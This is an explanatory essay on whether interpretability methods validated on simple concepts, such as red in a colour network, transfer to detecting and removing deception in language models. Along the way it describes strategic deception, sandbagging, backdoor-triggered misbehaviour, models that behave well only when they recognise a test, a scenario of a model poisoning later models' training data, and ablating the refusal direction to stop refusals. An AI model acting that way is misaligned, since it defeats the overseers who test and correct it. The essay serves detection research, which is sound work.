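# Whether interpretability methods validated on simple concepts transfer to deception

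## Easy concepts, deception and what transfer would mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes internally. One hope is to use it to catch a language model that deceives people, or to remove the model's ability to deceive. Researchers usually test a new method on a simpler concept first. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained a small network to compress and reproduce colours, fixing in advance where it would represent red. They then deleted red and left lime, purple and grey intact. Red is an easy concept because its ground truth is clear and labelling examples takes little effort. The truth of a simple factual claim, such as whether Paris is in France, is another easy concept. Deception in a large language model, the target concept,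 has neither advantage. The question is what success with red shows about finding and removing deception.

Researchers disagree about how much validating a method on easier concepts or smaller models first can show. They disagree partly because the words "deception" and "transfer" are used loosely, so both need clear definitions, as do the tools.

### Reading and changing a network's internal state

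A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta used in many deception experiments, each list has 8,192 entries. Each list defines a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Most of the methods discussed here assume that a concept has a direction, and that the more of the concept the input contains, the further the activations lie along that direction.

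A linear probe detects a concept by multiplying the activations by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results to get one score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two usual ways of obtaining the direction. One of them, the difference of means, needs no training. It subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive examples: d = μ₊ − μ₋. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, and that honest answers average (1, 1) and lies average (1, 3). Then d is (0, 2), because the first coordinate has the same average in both groups. A new answer at (5, 3) scores 6, the same as the average lie, because its unusual first coordinate does not affect the score.

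Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and an offset b that make 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · x + b, close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. The weights w are the direction. This method often detects deception better, but it will use anything that separates the training examples, and usually many things do. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that with fewer examples than dimensions, many different directions fit the same training set. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show which direction the probe has found.

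Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Ablation means removing the direction. For activations z and a direction v of length 1, ablation gives z′ = z − (z · v)v, which subtracts the part of z that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. A permanent version sets to zero the weights that write and read that part of the activations.

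A method that detects deception may not be able to steer it, so finding deception and removing it need separate tests. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards deception. This shifted the model's judgements of whether an assistant in a transcript had been deceptive, but hardly changed the text the model wrote itself. On scenarios different from the training data, a second model's ratings of how deceptive the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 10, moved by at most 1.4 points. Bajwa and Poesio tested only whether steering could increase deception, not whether the same directions would reduce it, which would be more useful to know for safety.

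### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If two honest answers score 0.1 and 0.4, and two lies score 0.3 and 0.9, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. But it overstates the performance of a detector whose threshold would have to change from one setting to the next.

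Guessing gives 0.5. A lower value means the ranking is inverted, so honest answers tend to score higher than lies. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested five linear probes and found that each inverted the ranking on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

A probe whose outputs are inverted has still picked up a signal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, an almost perfect inversion. The true bit and the answer the task called for were opposites with rivals but always the same with allies, so the training data could not show which of them the probe tracked.

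### False statements, lies and deception

A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. If it names the wrong winner of an election because its training data end before the vote, it has made a mistake but has not lied. The difference matters because many tests of "honesty" actually measure accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

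In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie, which assumes that the model still believed its first answer. "Belief" here need not imply an inner life. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the working definition that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does.

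Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also distinguish conditioned deception from strategic deception. Their example of conditioned deception is a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It misleads Alice, but probably as a learned response to her name, without reasoning about what she will believe. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be doing the same. Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model would be deceiving strategically if it did badly on a test on purpose because it had reasoned that a modest score would make its release more likely.

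Habit and deception may produce the same sentence, so we can tell them apart by changing the circumstances. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. A poker player who is bluffing to deceive will stop when the opponent is sure to call. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction in causal terms, between repeating a misconception because the false continuation is the likely one and choosing a falsehood because it misleads.

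Lying and strategic deception overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model that writes dialogue for a villain asserts falsehoods without trying to fool anybody. A model can also conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog observes. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about using lie detection as a substitute for deception detection, since a deceiver must at least be able to state a known falsehood. They suggest asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the replies. That would partly narrow the gap between detecting lies and detecting deception, because a direct question is harder to answer with a misleading truth, but only if the questioner thinks to ask the right one.

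### Why deception is the case people care about

Most faults in a model show up when someone tests for them. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which developers can measure in a chatbot and reduce by changing its training. But a strategically deceptive model might behave well only while it is being tested. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a scenario in which a model acquires aims its developers did not intend, passes its evaluation by deceiving the evaluators, and does harm after release, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models.

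Such a model would need to tell a test from real use, and current models can do this fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The AUROCs ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. This measures whether models can make the distinction when asked, but not whether they tend to act on it, for which there is some separate evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which covert behaviour rose when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked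 that it was being evaluated. A detector that works on activations is appealing because it does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

### Transfer of a detector and transfer of a procedure

"The method transfers to deception" can mean that a detector trained on an easy concept also works, unchanged, on deception. It can also mean that the same procedure works when researchers repeat it from the start on examples of deception. They would collect contrasting examples, compute a direction, choose a layer, and then probe, steer or ablate. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the other.

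For red, we can only ask whether the procedure transfers, because the direction that represents red in a colour network of four or five dimensions has no counterpart in a language model. For the truth of simple facts, we can also ask whether the trained detector transfers, since a single model handles both facts and lies. The two answers can differ on the same data. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on simple true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, barely above guessing. A probe trained by the same recipe on the sycophantic lies themselves scored above 0.95, so the procedure transferred even though the detector did not. *The Geometry of Lies* describes the same pattern in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. On the benchmark's questions about hazardous knowledge, only the probe trained on its own examples detected the lies.

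In Jayabahu's experiments, retraining probes for a new setting helped in one case and made results less reliable in another. A direction fitted on prompts that stated the secret bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out, while probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. But across fourteen variants of the instruction to deceive, refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The refitted probes were trained only on truthful conversations under each variant, so each refit risked learning the wrong feature.

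The two questions call for different evidence. Testing a detector means freezing it and scoring it on labelled examples of deception that it has never seen. In the best-known success of this kind, Anthropic researchers built a probe using only the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe caught models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. This is most likely conditioned deception under the definitions above, and the researchers left open whether the probe would work on deception that arose without such training.

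Testing a procedure requires labelled deception for training as well as for the test, and such labels are hard to get. The test cases must also differ from the training set, because success on similar cases is easy. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, three of five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. On stories in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie, the best of them scored 0.706.

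The same steering procedure can produce very different results across concepts, even easy ones. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered with differences of means on 24 concepts, each with two clear-cut answers. For the continent a place belongs to, steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.77 in one model. For whether a number is odd or even, the change was typically below 0.01, though both concepts are trivial to label. Billa could predict how well steering would work by passing the model's activations from partway through straight to its output stage and checking whether they already pointed to the right answer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models).

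Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied one steering method to 50 behaviours. Ease of labelling was again a poor guide to how well steering worked. Steering towards misaligned behaviours, including deception, scored 71.3 out of 100, slightly higher than instructing the same model to behave that way. Steering towards capital letters, which are easy to check, often did worse than the instruction. However, the steered answers lost much of their relevance to the question.

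Researchers have had some success applying ablation directly to lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that switching off 12 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut its lying to the level of its ordinary mistakes. Other results suggest that deception may be harder to remove completely. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy, then projected out the direction each probe had used and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Some of these may track features that merely accompany deceptive arguments. But if a few carry deception itself, ablating the first direction a probe finds would leave the others in place. Fraser and Wielopolski avoided this problem for the concept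 of red by reserving a single dimension for it during training.

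## The case for starting with easy concepts

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, treats the colour experiments as the first stage of a programme that is meant to end with dangerous behaviour in large language models. The argument for working in this order has four premises:

1. Neural networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space.
2. A method that uses only this geometry does not depend on what the concept is. It needs examples with and without the concept, and the arithmetic is the same for red as for deception.
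3. In a simple domain, researchers can usually work out why a method failed.
4. Labels in a simple domain cost almost nothing, so researchers can run many experiments and check each one for side effects.

If a model represents red and deception with the same kind of geometry, a procedure that works on one should work on the other. Even if the geometry differs, a method's faults are easier to find and repair on a concept like red, where labels are readily available and failures are simple to explain.

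### Concepts as directions

*Representation Analysis, A Reading Path* (2026) traces the idea that networks represent concepts as directions back to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

Safety researchers took up the idea in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues named it representation engineering. They ran models on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, extracted a direction from the difference in activations, and used it to monitor and steer the models. In the same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied simple true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. A direction fitted on statements about one subject often separated true from false statements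 about another, though how far such directions generalise is disputed. Pushing the activations along the direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true.

The best-known success in removing a behaviour concerns refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Removing this direction throughout the network largely stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that this edit left the models' other abilities almost intact.

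Refusal is an abstract behaviour that models learn in training, so this result suggests that the method is not limited to concrete concepts such as colours. But refusal is still an easy concept in that anyone who reads an answer can see whether the model refused.

Researchers have since found exceptions to the first premise. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering direction varies greatly between inputs, and that for some concepts it often pushes the model the wrong way. Older evidence also suggests that when part of a network is ablated, the rest of the network can compensate.

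A concept as simple as red may also have more than one direction. In a progress update on his Manifund fundraising page, *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, Fraser describes training a small model to mix colours written either as names or as hex codes, such as #f00 for red. The model learned both notations but represented the same colour differently in each. A variant that saw both notations in the same equation could mix colours across them, but still kept the two representations separate. If red can have two representations in a model trained only on colours, deception could well have many in a large language model. The dozens of directions that Boxo and colleagues found for deceptive arguments are consistent with that.

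The first premise is often true, but researchers who search a finished model for a concept cannot be sure they have found all of it. Fraser's method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, tries to avoid the search by choosing the direction before training. This makes the first premise true by design, at least for the chosen concept, but it requires control over training.

### Anchoring red in a colour network

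The colour network, of a type called an autoencoder, takes a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, turns them into a point z in four dimensions, and reconstructs the colour from that point. Ordinary training would minimise only the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between input and output, averaged over the three numbers. Fraser and Wielopolski added one step and several penalties that control where the points fall:

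| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | ẑ = z / ‖z‖ | every colour | puts all colours on a sphere of radius 1 |
| Separate | average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours | every colour | stops colours from bunching together |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ · v | colours labelled red | pulls red towards the chosen direction v |
| Anti-subspace | ẑ₁² | every colour | pushes colours off the axis reserved for red |

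After normalisation, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how similarly the network represents two colours. The separation penalty raises this cosine to the hundredth power, so only near-duplicates contribute much. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001. The anchor penalty falls to zero when a red example lies exactly at v = (1, 0, 0, 0). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of the penalties. The first version of the network did not use the anti-subspace penalty.

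Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labelled red, and Fraser and Wielopolski deliberately made the labels noisy to imitate the imperfect labels an abstract concept would get. So few labels were probably enough because the network already tends to keep similar colours close together, so fixing the position of red also roughly fixes the position of orange. Fraser suspects the method will carry over to language models, partly because related concepts tend to cluster there too. The method would also need to anchor only a few concepts, since only a small fraction of what a large model represents bears on safety. Because the anchor penalises the network for putting red in the wrong place, not for representing it, Fraser expects no pressure to hide the concept.

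Fraser and Wielopolski first tried removing red while the network was running, by subtracting the part of each point that lies along v. They assumed the network would then output middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so each number would be off by 0.5, giving an average squared error of 0.25. The measured error was 0.284, while the errors for lime and purple stayed at zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every grey from black up to two-thirds of full brightness gives an error between 0.22 and 0.33. The network in fact turned red into a dark grey. The pattern across other colours is more convincing. If subtracting the direction works as intended, the error should grow with the square of the cosine between a colour and red, so a colour at 60 degrees to red should have a quarter of red's error. This relationship accounted for 99% of the variation in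 error.

The second test, deleting red permanently by setting weights to zero, at first damaged cyan as well. Red's error rose by 0.33 and cyan's by 0.34. Cyan is the opposite of red, with full green and blue and no red, and the network had placed it at the other end of the red axis. Fraser explains in *Experiment 2.8*, one of the project's lab reports, that deleting a dimension removes both of its ends, whereas the earlier interventions could act on red's end alone.

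Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by reserving the axis for red. They gave the network a fifth dimension and added the anti-subspace penalty, along with another that pushes colours away from the point opposite red. Both penalties start strong, to clear the axis while the network is still easy to reshape, and then weaken so that the anchor can pull red into the empty space. The penalties apply to every colour, so they need no labels. Deleting the dimension then raised red's error to 0.343 and left cyan intact, compared with a predicted error for red of 0.333, the average if the network replaces red with a random colour.

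All these figures come from the most selective network among those that did best in 60 training runs. Suppression worked about equally well across the runs, but deletion varied a good deal. Similarity to red explained 0.95 ± 0.02 of the variation for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion. Fraser has since reported that he solved this by specifying what red should turn into once its own dimension is gone. Choosing the best run also took far more information than 83 labels, because Fraser and Wielopolski ranked the networks by how closely the damage to each colour followed its true similarity to red. They could calculate that similarity for any colour, but nobody can calculate how similar a sentence is to deception.

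The problem with cyan supports the claim that failures in a simple domain are easy to understand. The experimenters could test every colour, see which one was affected, and trace the cause to its position. If deception shared an axis with some useful ability in a language model, such as understanding other people's mistakes, deleting the axis would damage that ability too, and the researchers might never think to test it.

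### Moving to a transformer

Large language models are transformers, a different kind of network from the colour autoencoder. In 2026 Fraser repeated the anchoring step in a very small transformer, with 64 dimensions, trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple". The language has 216 colours, using six levels each of red, green and blue. The model receives each colour as an arbitrary symbol, but it learned from the equations that orange is close to red. A linear probe fitted on 215 of the colours could roughly recover the position of the remaining one.

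Fraser wanted the labels to resemble those available for real text, where someone might mark a whole tweet as containing a lie without saying which words. Each label therefore applied to a whole equation and showed only that red occurred somewhere in it. Even pure red received the label only 8% of the time, and about 0.12% of the training lines were labeled.

Used alone, the anchor pulled all the other colours towards red's direction. The anti-subspace penalty, which had helped protect cyan in the autoencoder, restored the separation. A new problem was that the anchor pulled equally on every token in a labelled equation, including the plus sign. Fraser replaced the average over tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on whichever token is already closest to the anchor. The pull then fell mostly on the red token, although the labels did not identify which token was red.

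Anchored models stayed within 0.02 of the accuracy of models without an anchor. This is modest evidence that a procedure developed on a simpler system can transfer to another architecture, since the same penalty was useful in both. But the concept was still red, so the experiment did not test transfer to a different concept.

Fraser's latest update on Manifund lists removing red from the transformer as untested and schedules it for the next stage. This could be harder than in the autoencoder, where all information about a colour has to pass through the same few numbers. In a transformer, information can also skip past a layer or reach one token from another, so the model might recover red after an intervention has removed it. Fraser raises this possibility in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post from May 2026.

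### The route from red to safety

In his original Manifund funding proposal, *Concept anchored representation engineering for alignment*, Fraser planned to go directly from small transformers to abstract concepts such as deception and harmfulness in language models, and allowed six to nine weeks for that step. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus and had recommended the project to a funder, was wary of the jump to deception and asked which simpler interventions Fraser could demonstrate in small language models first. But he also warned that the project might stay with toy systems for too long.

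The current plan has more stages. Within the colour language, Fraser will first anchor an operation, such as addition, instead of an attribute like redness. He will then have the model both complete equations and judge whether equations are correct, to find out whether suppressing a concept can impair the first task without impairing the second. The equivalent language model would recognise a bad behaviour but be unable to produce it. This would be valuable in the case of deception, because a model that cannot recognise deception would be of little use for catching it in others.

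The next stage is a small language model trained from scratch, with sentiment, formality and refusal as the first concepts. The last stage is an already trained model with public weights. This will be a severe test, because one reason Fraser and Wielopolski give for anchoring concepts during training is that networks become harder to reshape as training goes on.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the lead candidate for a target that matters for safety. It is a sensible intermediate step because researchers can measure it fairly easily, as Ying and colleagues did, and because it is closer to deception than sentiment or formality is, given that a sycophantic answer may be a lie.

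Fraser has also become more cautious in describing what red stands for. One version of *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes red as a stand-in for deception, while the current version describes it as a stand-in for the Golden Gate Bridge. This comparison is fairer because the bridge is also an easy concept, but it leaves open most of the question of whether the method would work on deception.

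### Proxy tasks and the risk of drift

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, has a different argument for not working directly on the final goal. The team wants to make future AI systems safe, but nobody can run experiments on those systems yet. It argues that researchers therefore need proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give objective feedback now. The team considers a proxy good if success on it should make a researcher more confident of progress towards that goal.

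The team reached this view partly through its own experience with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate concepts without using labels. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately these concepts reproduced the original activations. Accuracy improved, but the team could not say how much was enough for any practical purpose. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built from these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data. Mostly they didn't, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

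There is also no obvious way to predict results for deception from reconstruction errors for colours. An error of 0.284, against a predicted 0.25, shows only that the intervention removed red about as expected.

The team's leading example of a useful result is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This supports the second premise of the case for easy concepts, because simple steering along a direction for an abstract concept measurably changed how a large commercial model behaved. The steering was also immediately useful because it exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

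But the proxy-task argument gives little support to starting with colours. The team leaves toy models and tiny language models off its list of recommended settings because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that do not occur in the most capable models. It will accept such work only with an unusually convincing account of how the work serves the real goal. Fraser's justification, in the project's code repository *SCA2*, is that a negative result in a language model would be hard to interpret, because the method might have failed or one of many other things might have gone wrong in training.

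Both sides have a point. A failure is more informative in a clean domain such as colours, where few causes other than a broken method could explain it. But success on colours is poor evidence that anchoring will work on deception, and success in a more realistic domain would be stronger evidence.

The DeepMind team acknowledges that a proxy task can diverge from the goal it was meant to represent once researchers optimise for it, an instance of Goodhart's law. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model reasoning that it ought to lie. The detector could do extremely well on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways in which the proxy and the goal could diverge, and changing the proxy when they do. This is good advice, but it gives researchers no way to recognise when the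 divergence has begun.

In the colour programme, the risk comes from tuning. The version of the autoencoder that protected cyan needed ten settings for the strength and timing of its penalties, and Fraser later searched over the transformer's settings too. He was looking partly for smooth grading, in which red lies closest to the anchor, orange some way off, and unrelated colours at right angles to it. Colours shade into one another like this, but deception may not, so a recipe tuned for smooth grading could keep improving on colours without getting better at deception. More colour experiments would not reveal this problem, so Fraser would have to try the recipe on deception or something close to it, with labels he could trust.

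## The case that easy concepts tell us little about deception

Success on red shows that a method can find or remove a concept that a network represents along one direction. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, question whether deception has such a direction. Applied to red, their argument is that redness is a property of an input, whereas we call someone deceptive because of what they believe and intend. Interpretability describes the computations inside a network, and nothing guarantees that any single part of a computation matches a belief or an intention. If no part matches deception, a method tested only on concepts with a matching part could fail on deception.

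### Properties of an input and states of an agent

Whether a colour is red depends only on the three numbers that go into the network, but whether "I had no inside information" is deceptive depends on who says it and why. The sentence could be true, mistaken, a line in a play or a lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether the machine will trade on insider information, and the other whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. An observer who saw only those cases would call the machine deceitful, but nothing in it selected silence for its effect on anyone.

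The truth of a simple fact is closer to deception than the concept of red is, because a model can believe a fact. But the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that finding the active concepts in a network doesn't show how it combines or uses them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know which, the statement could be a goal, a prediction or something the system is supposing. Researchers have had some success in probing for whole statements, for example by reading the position of the pieces from a network that plays the board game Othello. But Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Strategic deception requires a goal as well as a belief, so a probe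 for true and false statements could cover only part of it.

A model can also have a trait without representing it. Anthropic found a feature in one of its models that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a model could flatter a user without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Conversely, a model summarising a spy novel presumably uses the concept of deception without deceiving anyone. So finding a direction for the concept of deception would not be enough to tell us when a model is deceiving.

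### Intentional and algorithmic descriptions

Angelou and Smith explain the gap in terms of two levels of description. An intentional description treats a system as an agent and predicts its behaviour from its beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. For example, a user might say of a chatbot, "It thinks I'm using a different software package." An algorithmic description, such as a list of the attention heads and directions that led to the chatbot's answer, sets out the steps by which the system produces its behaviour.

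The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems really have beliefs and intentions, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges is highly controversial. In an example of Dennett's, if Martians invaded the Earth, we would do well to treat them as having plans even if we knew very little about what was inside them. Angelou and Smith think that strategic deception can only be defined in intentional terms, because it requires beliefs about what other people think. An insect's camouflage also misleads, but we can define camouflage without attributing beliefs to the insect.

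A detector that reads activations has to infer an intentional state from what happens at the algorithmic level. This would be easiest if a single internal variable indicated whether the model was in that state, which Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence. Their example is the refusal direction, which lets researchers replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading of one variable. They think much interpretability research relies on the unstated assumption that other intentional states will work the same way, and they describe several ways deception might differ.

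### How the correspondence can fail

Deception could consist of simpler states that each have their own direction. Suppose a network has one direction for whether it believes a statement (1) or disbelieves it (−1), and another for whether it asserts the statement (1) or denies it (−1). The model lies when the two values differ, so the lies are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the honest answers are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both pairs average (0, 0) if all four cases are equally common, so the difference of means is zero. No other weighting of the two values can put both lies above both honest answers. A researcher could find each direction easily and still find none for lying, unless the network also computed the mismatch somewhere. They could detect lies by combining the two readings by hand, but only if they already knew which parts to combine. This is why Angelou and Smith recommend studying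 the components of strategic deception separately.

A network may also represent the same thing more than once. Angelou and Smith imagine a network that represents one fact in three slightly different ways and uses one or another depending on how a question is phrased. A probe trained on one phrasing could miss the other representations. Fraser's colour transformer also had more than one representation of red, so redundancy is not limited to abstract concepts, and researchers can practise dealing with it on easy ones.

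*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) offers a possible example of models representing sycophancy in two ways. Steering two models towards selected critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% and 98% as much as steering with a direction taken from examples of sycophancy. The role directions had little geometric overlap with the sycophancy direction. But different directions can act on the same mechanism, so this doesn't establish that the models have two representations of sycophancy.

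Deception would be hardest to detect if the model represented it only tacitly, meaning that its deception follows a regular pattern but no internal variable stands for deception. A standard example from chess is the discovered attack, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that the piece behind it threatens something. A program that searches through moves and counter-moves may play discovered attacks so often that opponents learn to expect them. Yet Smith and colleagues point out that the program need not have any feature for a discovered attack. Each one may just be the move that came out best in that search.

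In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search. Suppose AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. A researcher could find the decision inside the program, but the reasons for it might exist only at the level of the whole system.

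Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains in more detail how a program can behave as if it had a goal that it never represents. Dennett had reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the program stated this goal. Cummins imagines a program that considers its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If the program prefers aggressive moves, few moves will be acceptable early in the game, so it will bring out the queen. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents regularly force it to use the queen to protect its knights. The cause would then lie partly in how the opponents play, so examining the program alone would not reveal it.

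A language model could deceive tacitly if it chose answers by comparing their likely results and misled people whenever that worked best. Its behaviour would change with what its listeners believed, as we would expect of strategic deception, but it would have no deception variable for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues don't consider it very plausible that language models run this kind of search internally, though they think models that reason in their activations instead of words might come closer. They use the chess program to show that regular behaviour can arise without a shared internal cause.

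Angelou and Smith suggest that looking for a deception variable in such a system might be a category mistake. They compare it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. One commenter on their post thought this went too far, because some part of the network must still produce the deception, and narrowing it down to even half the network would be progress. They replied that the part might turn out to be the whole model, which would satisfy the commenter's point in principle but wouldn't help someone building a probe.

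Smith and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which someone stores a language model's answers to a very large number of questions in a lookup table. An outside observer would judge some of the answers to be lies. Each answer's address in the table is computed by scrambling the question, so the addresses of the lies have nothing in common. A probe trained on the addresses of some lies could not identify the others. Nobody could build such a table for every possible conversation, because it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. But a real network could memorise some of its responses in a similar way.

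These cases also suggest that easy concepts could be used to test probes for false positives. A commenter on Smith's essay wondered whether someone could build a toy model that represents something only tacitly. Researchers would know in advance that there was no direction to find, and could check whether their probes found one anyway. Fraser's colour experiments can't provide this test because they give red a direction by design.

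### What Smith and colleagues expect

The chess program and the lookup table show only what is possible, not how likely it is. For simpler kinds of deception, such as a trained response to a trigger, Smith and colleagues expect by default that models will use "bespoke non-universal mechanisms", so that each learned behavior works in its own way. If so, there would be no reason to expect a detector trained on one of these behaviors to work on another, or on strategic deception. They also think a detector that caught every case of strategic deception might miss these simpler kinds.

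They present this as an expectation, not an experimental result, and it applies less clearly to strategic deception itself. They observe that models in 2025 could generally carry out a complicated plan only by writing it out, so most cases of strategic deception had a written plan in common. That common feature may disappear as models learn to do more of their reasoning silently.

Smith and colleagues also accept that detectors trained on simple deception might work on the cases that matter, writing that their objection "is not that such generalisation will definitely fail". They compare this to steering, where a direction computed from a single pair of prompts often works reasonably well. But they argue that nobody can currently test for such generalisation, because of three problems in labelling examples as strategic deception. Even if a detector did generalise, developers would need evidence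 of this before a high score could justify a costly step, such as pausing a model's release.

Even with this concession, the argument from abstraction undercuts the inference from success on red to success on deception. That inference assumes a simple correspondence that only research on deception, or on something much closer to it than colour, could confirm. But the argument gives no reason to think that a method that succeeds on red will fail on deception.

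### Judging success from the output

Gerard Boxo reaches a similar conclusion with a more practical argument in *gerard boxo's shortform*. Much of a probe's appeal is that researchers can train it on a few examples of deception without understanding the network. Boxo argues that they will still need to understand the network when they check whether the probe works.

When a probe flags a prompt as a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around a model's safety training, someone can read the prompt and decide whether the probe was right. Boxo considers probes a reasonable tool for such tasks. Internal deception is harder to check because a deceptive model and a mistaken one can write the same sentence. To label the sentence, researchers may need to know the model's internal state, which is what the probe was meant to detect.

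The usual workarounds have their own problems. If researchers prompt a model to deceive, the probe may learn to detect traces of the prompt. If they train a model organism to deceive, they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need to compare its scores with those of benign models, since a high score means little on its own. But models trained in different ways can write answers that differ in length, style or even language, and any of these differences could shift the scores.

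Red and refusal are both easy concepts by Boxo's criterion, because researchers can check the results from the output alone. Success on them therefore doesn't test the step where Boxo expects research on deception to run into trouble.

Boxo accepts that extensive behavioural tests may turn out to be good enough to supply the labels. A commenter on the post adds that developers could use probes to block a model's riskiest actions even if they couldn't check how well the probes work in real use. The commenter calls this "obviously scary" but thinks it would probably reduce risk a little. That seems right where false alarms do little harm, but it is a reason to use an unproven probe, not evidence that the probe works.

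### Refusal as a counterexample

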